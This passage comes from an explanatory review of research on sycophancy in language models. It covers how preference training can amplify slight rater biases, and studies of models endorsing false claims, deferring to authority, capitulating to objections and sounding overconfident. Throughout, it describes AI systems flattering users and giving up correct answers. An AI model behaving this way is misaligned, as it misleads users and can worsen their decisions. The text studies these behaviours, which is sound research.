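Real answers vary more than this. Some agreeing answers are tactful and others fawning, and the reward model scores them differently. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a general result. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and 0 for an answer that does not, and let r be the answer's reward score. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, e^(r/β), and rescales the results to sum to one. It follows that

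change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the reference model's answers, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. Z is the average weight. Because A is always 0 or 1, the result also has a more readable form:

q − a = a(1 − a)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here a is the reference model's agreement rate, q is the trained model's agreement rate, M₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, and M₀ is the average weight of the correcting answers. In the example, setting the correction's score to zero gives M₀ = 1 and M₁ = 7.4. Z is then 2.9, so the agreement rate increases by 0.21 × 6.4 / 2.9, or 46 percentage points.

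Agreement increases if and only if M₁ is larger than M₀, so optimisation creates sycophancy only when the reward already favours it in some way. The size of the change also depends on a(1 − a), which is largest when the reference model is unsure and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. If the reference model endorsed the 21-point game 1% of the time, the same raters and β would raise that to just 7%.

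### When average scores are a poor guide

With weak optimisation, meaning a large β, the weight e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the result simplifies to

q − a ≈ a(1 − a) Δ / β

The reward tilt, Δ, is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. If Δ is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement. Shapira and colleagues call this condition the mean gap. Δ is much easier to measure than M₁ and M₀, and their later results and experiments rely on it.

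The condition is less dependable at the small values of β that developers typically use. A small β means strong optimisation, which gives enormous weight to the highest-scoring answers, even rare ones. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the remaining 1%, which are unusually good explanations, score 2. Agreeing answers therefore score higher on average. At β = 1, a model that started at 30% ends up agreeing 52% of the time. At β = 0.1, it agrees only 0.2% of the time, because almost all its answers are now the unusually good explanations. Shapira and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that the direction of the change can reverse as optimisation gets stronger. It can also reverse the other way, if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally appealing.

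### Which comparisons produce the tilt

The tilt has to come from the raters' choices. When both answers in a comparison agree with the user, or both correct the user, the rater's choice gives no direct information about which kind deserves the higher score. Shapira and colleagues therefore look only at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing and one correcting answer. For each such pair, let P be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds:

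B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' choices exactly and there are enough ratings, B equals the reward tilt. For the 55% preference, it is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

Because B is an average of log-odds, it can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is embarrassing flattery that wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons with corrections, but B is about −0.09. Very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. At β = 0.1, however, agreement would rise from 30% to 96%, because training would eliminate the embarrassing answers and make the other agreeing answers more common. Even if raters severely punish crude flattery, training may therefore produce a model that flatters skilfully.

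Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Raters as a group can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt is still at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' split on mixed pairs, and every actual and predicted split lies between δ and 1 − δ. If no split is more lopsided than 80 to 20, then δ is 0.2, and a uniform 55% preference guarantees a positive tilt only if the average error is below about 3 percentage points. With larger errors the sign can be wrong. Their counterexample has four answers, a B of 0.32 and a tilt of −0.07.

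B can be positive because raters reward support for the user regardless of their own beliefs, or because they share the user's misconception and reward the answer that matches their own view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training on it. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The same kind of amplification occurs. Let U be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The theorem for this case is

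change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

Selecting the highest-scoring of N candidates multiplies each answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the answer's score percentile written as a fraction. With 16 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while an answer at the median is almost never selected.

Only the ranking of the answers matters here, so a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correcting one, the user sees a correction only when all N candidates are corrections. For a model that agrees 30% of the time, four candidates raise agreement to 76%, the same as in the training example, and 16 raise it to 99.7%. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, which weakens the effect.

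### How often reward models favour agreement

These theorems apply only when the reward favours agreement. To find out how often it does, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) released with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user replies to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

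For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

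The reward models favoured correction on most prompts. This is only partly reassuring for developers, because the average over all prompts can look good even when agreement increases on a third of them.

Weaknesses in the measurement could also inflate the figure. The two instructions may have produced responses that differed in tone or length as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models might have been responding to an encouraging style. The prompt templates they list also include one in which the user suggests the correct answer, so preferring agreement is not a fault in that case.

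In a second test, Shapira and colleagues checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts into those with positive and negative tilt, then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N increased, sycophantic answers became more common on the positive-tilt prompts and less common on the negative-tilt ones. This confirms that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. It is weaker evidence about human raters, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of Llama 3 that had gone on to reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than an instruction-tuned version.

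### Whether raters prefer to see the user agreed with

People suspected that raters reward agreement before the theory was developed. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more when users said they liked it, and their accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

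They then looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer by more than about six points. A six-point advantage is a split of 56 to 44, almost the same as in the worked example, so in theory even a preference this weak is enough for strong amplification.

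But truthfulness also raised an answer's rating. An answer that endorses a user's false claim gains from agreeing and loses from being untrue, so its overall rating could end up higher or lower. This is consistent with reward models that favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model (or reward model) used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also favoured well-explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

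These raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves and had no internet access, and the endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment therefore shows more about how easily a persuasive falsehood can mislead a rater than about whether raters want the user to hear agreement. The difference between corrections with and without explanations also suggests that some of the apparent preference for sycophancy is a preference for fuller answers.

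Advice about personal problems is harder to study because it often has no correct answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the self-image a person wants others to accept. It counts an answer as socially sycophantic if the answer protects the user's face too much. Across eight models, 76% of answers offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human answers to the same questions. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, compared with 60% for humans.

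The team also examined 1,404 requests for advice in three preference data sets. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect, hedged language. Raters showed no detectable preference for answers that accepted a questionable framing or avoided recommending action, the two behaviours that affect the substance of the advice. A model might still learn these behaviours along with the gentle tone if gentle answers also tend to be uncritical.

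People may be more receptive to flattery when the problem is their own. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. Yet the 2025 preprint reports that, in two of the experiments, they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who trained a model on such users' approval would be rewarding the harmful advice. OpenAI's rollback of an overly agreeable GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that this is a practical risk.

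### Agreement that the user deserved

Agreeing with someone who is right is correct, so most of this work has difficulty distinguishing sycophancy from justified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tries to separate the two by defining sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

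A language model first judges whether each of the user's claims is valid, false, unsupported, disputed or impossible to verify, then rates the response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time. This partly answers an objection by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), who point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy had not evaluated how people perceive it. However, the judges were study authors and finalised their labels after discussing the difficult cases.

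Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this grader to three collections of human preferences. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers who chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena consists of votes by users of a public website that compares models. Community Alignment has ratings from people in five countries and was designed to capture differences in values. For each collection, the researchers took the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 for Community Alignment. The margins were also positive in all three collections when measured with two other graders.

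The margins were often largest where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, they were about +14% in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Raters also disliked answers that contradicted a user who was right, and in Chatbot Arena they did so more strongly than they favored inappropriate agreement. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. The preferred answers generally gave more validation to users who seemed closed to disagreement.

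For inappropriate agreement alone, the margins shrink to +2.3, +2.0 and +0.1 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

These small margins understate what training could do with them. In more than 80% of pairs, both answers or neither agreed inappropriately, so those pairs add nothing to the margin. The theory of Shapira and colleagues concerns only the mixed pairs. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the only one with inappropriate agreement in 10.9% of pairs, and the rejected answer was the only one in 8.8%. Among the pairs that differed, the inappropriate answer therefore won about 55% of the time. Treating the corresponding shares as if they applied uniformly to every prompt gives the following illustration, again with a reference model that agrees 30% of the time:

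| Data set | Margin for inappropriate agreement | Its share of wins in mixed pairs | Agreement after training at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +2.3 points | 58% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | +2.0 points | 55% | 78% |
| Community Alignment | +0.1 points | 50.4% | 33% |

The last column is not a forecast, because the answers in a mixed pair differ in many other ways, the graders agreed only moderately about which answers were inappropriate, and averaging hides prompts on which raters strongly preferred correction. But the table shows that a margin of two points is compatible with a large effect, and that different raters with different instructions could remove most of it.

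A reward model may also learn less directly that agreement is good in general. If most users' claims in a data set are valid, raters will have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may extend that preference to other claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the ratings, so the importance of this effect is unknown.

### How much of the preference reaches the model

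Training experiments have so far found smaller or less consistent effects than the formula allows. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. The model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistaken attribution of a poem, but not every form of sycophancy increased. When they instead used best-of-N sampling with the same preference model, the model became less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or give a wrong answer the user had suggested.

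The preference model was still far from neutral, since a version that Sharma and colleagues had prompted to value truthfulness selected less sycophantic answers throughout. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, although *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) finds that capitulation in particular is largely absent from models trained only on text.

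Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, with a language model in place of human raters. Developers often have a language model score answers against a written rubric. The researchers chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write rubrics for them without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy anyway. The one for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric that suppressed it.

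The team trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics that emphasised a value and 36.93% with those that suppressed it, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. A neutral rubric gave 37.89%. Agreement was higher with the emphasising rubric for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at about six points. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but cannot show how common it is.

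An increase from 36.93% to 39.88% multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.13, compared with 7.4 in the worked example, which had a 55% preference and β = 0.1. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the experiment's training method rescales the scores within each group of answers, so a given score no longer corresponds to a fixed change in log-odds. The runs were also too short for the model to reach the optimum that the formula describes. The difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped.

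The two 2026 papers are therefore compatible. Shapira and colleagues prove that training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues find a preference that is slight, uneven and often justified. How much real training strengthens that preference remains in dispute. To settle this, researchers would need to train a model on real human ratings at several values of β and count how often it endorses false claims at each value. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

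### What the model knows about the user

A model can match a user's opinions only if it has information about them. The user may state an opinion, but many assistants now also have access to a stored profile or earlier conversations. In their third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of this information on 14 finished models. They wrote 3,298 messages, each in the voice of a fictional person and inviting agreement with a false, disputed or unverifiable claim. The models answered each message with and without added information about that person.

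A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the message, increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on the match between profile and message. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Even without a profile, earlier conversations on personal topics raised inappropriate agreement by about two points, including when they came from a different person. A long series of science and coding questions slightly lowered it.

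The researchers used synthetic people and designed synthetic messages to fit their profiles, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. The study also doesn't show that approval training taught the models to respond this way. A model trained only to predict text could also learn to use a description of the speaker, because people's statements usually fit who they are.

The differences between models were much larger than the average effect. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. Adding the profile raised it by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. All of these models are commercial or openly released assistants, and newer models have since replaced most of them. Even if raters everywhere mildly prefer agreement, that does not make every model sycophantic, and what developers do with the ratings evidently matters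 a great deal.

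## Which habits were there before approval training

A model has acquired a habit from approval only if it lacked the habit, or had less of it, beforehand. Researchers can check this by comparing versions of the model saved during training. The earliest is the base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning on sample answers then turns it into the reference model. A habit that the base model already has must come from the text. One that first appears at fine-tuning probably comes from the sample answers, and only later changes can be due to approval. Few developers publish a version from every stage, so much of the evidence comes from comparing only the base model with the finished one.

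### Conflicting reports on base models

In an early comparison, approval training seemed to make little difference to whether models favored users' views. Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave Anthropic's models short biographies of users, each followed by a question. In one, a researcher called Alice says that recent progress in her field has been remarkable, then asks whether the model agrees that most of the field's recent work is on the wrong track. The models strongly preferred the answer that matched the user's view. This preference grew with model size but hardly depended on the amount of RLHF, and even models without RLHF showed it. Perez and colleagues thought this unsurprising, because internet text contains many conversations between like-minded people.

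Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found the same growth with size in Google's PaLM models. They also found that instruction tuning made the 8-billion-parameter model repeat the user's opinion 26% more often. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, and it uses no human ratings. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned from their training data to tell a user's opinions from instructions.

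In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of the Perez tests on OpenAI's models and got a very different result. Each question had two options, so a model that ignored the biography would agree with the user about half the time. The base model davinci agreed 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two of the models with further training, clearly sided with the user.

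Several attempts to explain the difference failed. A researcher on the original paper suspected that the two analyses had counted agreement differently, but recalculating the OpenAI results with the paper's method barely changed them. Using the exact last words of Anthropic's prompt moved davinci only to 56.7%. Other readers wondered whether Anthropic's starting model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said it had not. The two companies' base models may have learned from different text, but outsiders cannot check this.

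Recent work on open models also found little deference in most base models. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added seven kinds of misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, including a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact and worked examples with wrong labels. They counted how often a model dropped a correct answer for the one the cue favoured. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did so 11 times, and the finished version about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base model's count was less than 4% of the finished model's.

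The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base version followed the cues more often than its finished version, possibly because its developers had used earlier chatbots to write some of its training text. OLMo-2, an open model with published versions from every training stage, followed the cues on 5.3% of the questions whose answers it had known. That rate rose to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

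### How firmness can pass for independence

A count of changed answers mixes two quantities. Yao and colleagues separate them by reading the probability that a model gives to each option, first with the plain question and then with an added line such as "I think the answer is B". Firmness is the model's initial preference for its own answer over the suggested one, on a logarithmic scale:

firmness = ln(P(own answer) / P(suggested answer))

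The push is how much the added line reduces this figure. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a base model gives a 75% probability that a ping-pong game goes to 11 points and 25% that it goes to 21, while the finished model gives 11 a probability of 99%. The base model's firmness is 1.1 and the finished model's is 4.6. A user then says that the answer is 21, with a push of 2 on both models, which multiplies the odds of 21 by about 7.4. The probability of 11 falls to 29% in the base model, which changes its answer, and to 93% in the finished model, which keeps its answer. Counting changed answers makes the finished model look more independent, although the remark influenced both models equally.

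Yao and colleagues applied this method to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions come from five families, OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, although Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model. Three of the four question sets cover exam subjects, school science and popular misconceptions, and the fourth comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of sycophancy. For each question, Yao and colleagues chose one wrong option at random and varied who claimed it was right, how reliable that person was said to be, and how strongly the claim was worded.

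Post-training made the lead of a model's first choice over its second two to twenty times as large. Accuracy rose much less, by a few points on three of the question sets and by up to 17 points on the misconceptions. The finished models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above the share of questions they got right. They changed their answers less often than their base models did, even though a claim in the prompt influenced them at least as much. This firmness protects right answers from bad suggestions, but it also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

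A larger study, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), makes the same separation and reaches a similar conclusion. It tested 56 open models, including 23 pairs of a base model and its finished version. Under pressure, the base models dropped 23.3% of their correct answers and the finished models dropped 16.3% on the same questions. The finished models did better almost entirely because they were firmer. The researchers detected no difference in how far pressure moved the two kinds of model, relative to how widely each model's own firmness varied. Small models did not benefit reliably. In six of the 23 pairs, the finished version was more vulnerable to its most damaging kind of pressure, and five of those six had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

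These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gupta and colleagues. A base model with little firmness should change its answers easily, but theirs almost never did, even though four of the five were the same ones Yao and colleagues used. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because Yao and colleagues added a single plain claim, while most of the cues Gupta and colleagues used were indirect. When Gupta and colleagues looked for traces of each cue in the base models' internal activations, they found the clearest trace for the explicit suggestion and hardly any for the other cues. Neither study tests this explanation, so it remains unclear how easily base models change their answers.

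### Deference to experts

Finished models tend to give more weight to claims from higher-status people. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line in which a person identified by their role endorsed an answer. Endorsements of wrong answers generally lowered accuracy more when the endorser ranked higher. On one set of medical questions, a first-year student's wrong answer lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by about 2 percentage points, while a board-certified physician's lowered it by about 36. The physician's error also made the model more confident. Models built for step-by-step reasoning were susceptible too, although the researchers recorded their answers without letting them reason first.

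Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, looked for this effect inside three models by training classifiers to identify the correct answer from the models' activations. In Gemma-2-9B, when a physician's wrong hint had changed the model's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% in the later layers. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the hinted answer had apparently replaced the correct one. Joswin and colleagues call this erasure. But they had trained the classifiers only on prompts without hints, so the correct answer might still have been present in a form the classifiers could not detect.

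*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested how language models respond to the same advice when it is attributed to experts, friends or other language models. The advisers in each group always agreed with one another and were right half the time. On a reading-comprehension test, four models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% for nine wrong language models. Wrong friends had about as much influence as wrong language models. The four models made mistakes on 10% to 12% of these questions even without advice, so the language models' advice added about five percentage points of error and the experts' about 25. When one expert and one language model disagreed, a model that changed its answer moved towards the expert 91% of the time.

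Following the experts did not help in this experiment, but the models had no information showing this. In ordinary text, an expert's claim is more likely to be true than a random person's. A model could learn to treat experts' claims as more reliable by learning to predict text, without anyone rewarding deference.

The deference depends on how the prompt presents the expert. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) finds that models follow a user's wrong opinion about equally often whatever expertise the user claims. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but tended to bet on the algorithm when they were given evidence of how each had performed.

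Studies that test only finished models cannot show when the ranking of sources arose. Yao and colleagues also tested base models and found that they already rank sources. The professor's claim moved every base model more than the same claim from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers made ten such comparisons between added sentences on each of four question sets, using five base models and their finished versions. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same sentence had the larger effect before and after post-training.

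That figure reflects more than the standing of the source. Only three of the ten comparisons are between different speakers. Four compare different wordings from the same speaker, such as saying and insisting, and three compare a claim with a sentence that merely mentions the option. The five pairs also include only four different base models, because Llama-3.1 appears in two pairs. Still, De Marez and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their pooled results, a wrong claim from an expert changed 55% of answers, while the same claim from a user who was very unsure changed 17%. The different kinds of pressure ranked in broadly the same order in 52 of the 56 models. At least 23 of the 56 were base models, so the order must have held in at least 19 of those.

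Approval training did not create this prestige-like bias. It may not be a true prestige bias, because a professor's title is direct evidence of knowledge as well as a sign of standing, and none of these experiments varied the two separately.

Post-training strengthened the bias in some models. In base models, all the sentences had fairly similar effects. Merely mentioning an option shifted its log-odds at least half as much as the professor's claim did. Compared with a mention alone, the professor multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7. In the finished versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor and the user each multiplied those odds by between 7 and 55. The effects were roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 family, which includes Tülu-3. Some of the finished models' deference to authority therefore came from post-training, but most of these comparisons cannot show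 which stage added it.

Base models also failed to discount unreliable sources. The unreliable stranger moved them about as much as a bare mention did. A discount appeared only after post-training, and it was small in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models but reached about four units in finished Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. Post-training can therefore also teach a model to give unreliable sources less weight.

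### Giving way when the user objects

Capitulation has a different history. In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues let each model answer, then objected without giving a reason or suggesting another answer: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They divided the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by firmness, to compare a base model with the models trained from it at the same level of certainty.

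The base models mostly kept their answers after an objection. When their answers to the exam questions are sorted into fifths by certainty, the base models gave up no more than 20% in any fifth, except the two least certain fifths for Qwen2.5, and almost none in the most certain fifth. Every post-trained version gave up its answers more often than its base model at every level of certainty. The finished models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. This comparison excludes OLMo-2, one of the four base models, because it stopped answering with a letter after the objection.

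The user's reply had a much larger effect when it named another answer. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of known questions when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. OLMo-2 gave up all its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. If models treated the reply as a fixed amount of evidence, they would keep firm answers more often than weak ones. Qwen2.5's finished version did, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, but the finished versions of OLMo-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral kept firm answers hardly more often than weak ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because the model changes its answer when the user disagrees, however confident it was.

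Base models largely lack capitulation, so it meets the first requirement for a habit learned from approval. The timing fits that explanation less well, because capitulation was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training, in both families with published intermediate versions. In Tülu-3 it was highest at that point and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo-2 it increased at every stage. Approval could still have influenced it indirectly if the sample answers came from chatbots trained on ratings, but the experiment cannot show whether this happened.

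Some studies find that base models do give way. *Sycophancy hides linearly in the attention heads* (Genadi and colleagues, 2026), cited by Yao and colleagues, reports that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half their answers when challenged. Yao and colleagues' own base models also gave way more often on the two-option questions from Sharma and colleagues, and Llama-3.1's base version followed a named alternative about half the time. A base model may also keep its answer for reasons unrelated to confidence, since it is continuing a transcript and repeating an earlier answer letter is often a likely continuation.

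The experiment covers only a small part of ordinary use, because the models chose a letter without reasoning first and the user objected only once. Repeated pressure or a longer explanation could produce different results. The researchers tested larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, only on one question set and with the claim placed before the question, so they have no evidence on how size affects capitulation.

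### When preference training increases capitulation

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, attribute most of the growth in sycophantic agreement to the preference stage. They tested OLMo-3-7B, a successor to OLMo-2, on 1,000 exam questions that it had answered correctly, using 11 objections of varying force. The model gave way 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, the preference stage. The final stage of training hardly changed this rate.

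Blank and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the training data were not more agreeable, so the obvious explanation does not hold. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model wrongly giving in to an objection. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Under the theory of reward tilt, training on such data should have made the model less sycophantic.

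The increase came instead from the models that wrote the answers. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The developers assumed the large model's answers would be better, but the large model also gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO trains a model to favour whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and this apparently included traces of a habit that no single example displayed. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the model gave way 35% of the time. The rate fell to 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred.

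Fifteen models were then trained on answers from different pairs of writers. The ratio between the two writers' capitulation rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase. This shows that fine-tuning on another chatbot's answers can pass on some of the habit, but makes it less likely that the habit would pass on at full strength.

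The same explanation fits the opposite trends in different model families. Tülu-3's developers had GPT models judge answers from a wide range of sources. Blank and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both found that capitulation fell slightly at the preference stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, capitulation more than doubled. The effect of preference training depends heavily on where the answers come from, even when the prompts and starting model stay the same.

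No human rater chose between the answers in either data set. In OLMo-3's main data, the preferred answer was either the large model's by default or the choice of a GPT judge. The increase from 12% to 32% is therefore evidence about preference training as a technique, but little evidence about what people approve of. Perez and colleagues did use human feedback, and found that agreement with the user's opinion hardly changed with more RLHF. But they measured agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt, which their base models already showed, so their result does not establish whether human approval teaches a model to give up an answer when someone objects.

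## How raters reward confidence, polish and familiarity

A rater who knows that a ping-pong game goes to 11 points can mark down an answer of 21. Many answers are harder to check, and raters have limited time, so they also judge by how confident, well argued and natural an answer sounds. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score answers on these cues as well as on content. Optimisation then makes the cues more common, whether or not the content improves.

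Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual accuracy affects ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also had trouble judging factual accuracy separately from other qualities. When the researchers showed them a response written for a different prompt, they marked it as less factual, even though irrelevance doesn't make a statement false. Response speed may also affect ratings. *compar:IA* (2026), a description of the French government's chatbot comparison site, warns that users may mistake a fast response for a more reliable one.

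These preferences differ from the copying habits defined earlier. A beginner at the ping-pong club who cannot judge skill may copy the player who looks most confident. The beginner has the bias, and that player may not be copying anyone. A model that learns to sound confident or argue smoothly is like that player, because it shows the signs people use to decide whom to trust. A preference for familiar wording is a content bias, because it concerns the text itself rather than how reliable the source seems.

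### Confidence

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors crowdworkers reported with their own careful annotations. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Across all answers, assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. That correlation alone does not show that tone raised the scores, since good answers may also sound surer. The researchers also acknowledge that their annotations were not strictly unbiased.

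Reward models learn raters' preference for confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a line stating a confidence between 0 and 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in the stated confidence, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even if the answer was bad. Training data for reward models rarely include confidence scores, so the preference presumably generalised from the tone of ordinary answers.

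*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a more natural expression of doubt, "I'm not entirely sure", on five reward models, four of them close to the best available. All five preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer introduced by this phrase. A sensible reward model would prefer the plain version only when the answer is correct, and the hedged version when it is wrong. Hedging a correct answer also made the models choose it over a wrong one less often, which lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average.

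As with agreement, even a weak preference could have a large effect. If 55% of raters prefer the unhedged wording, training at β = 0.1 would reduce the share of answers a model hedges from 50% to 12%, and the answers it still hedged would not necessarily be the ones most likely to be wrong.

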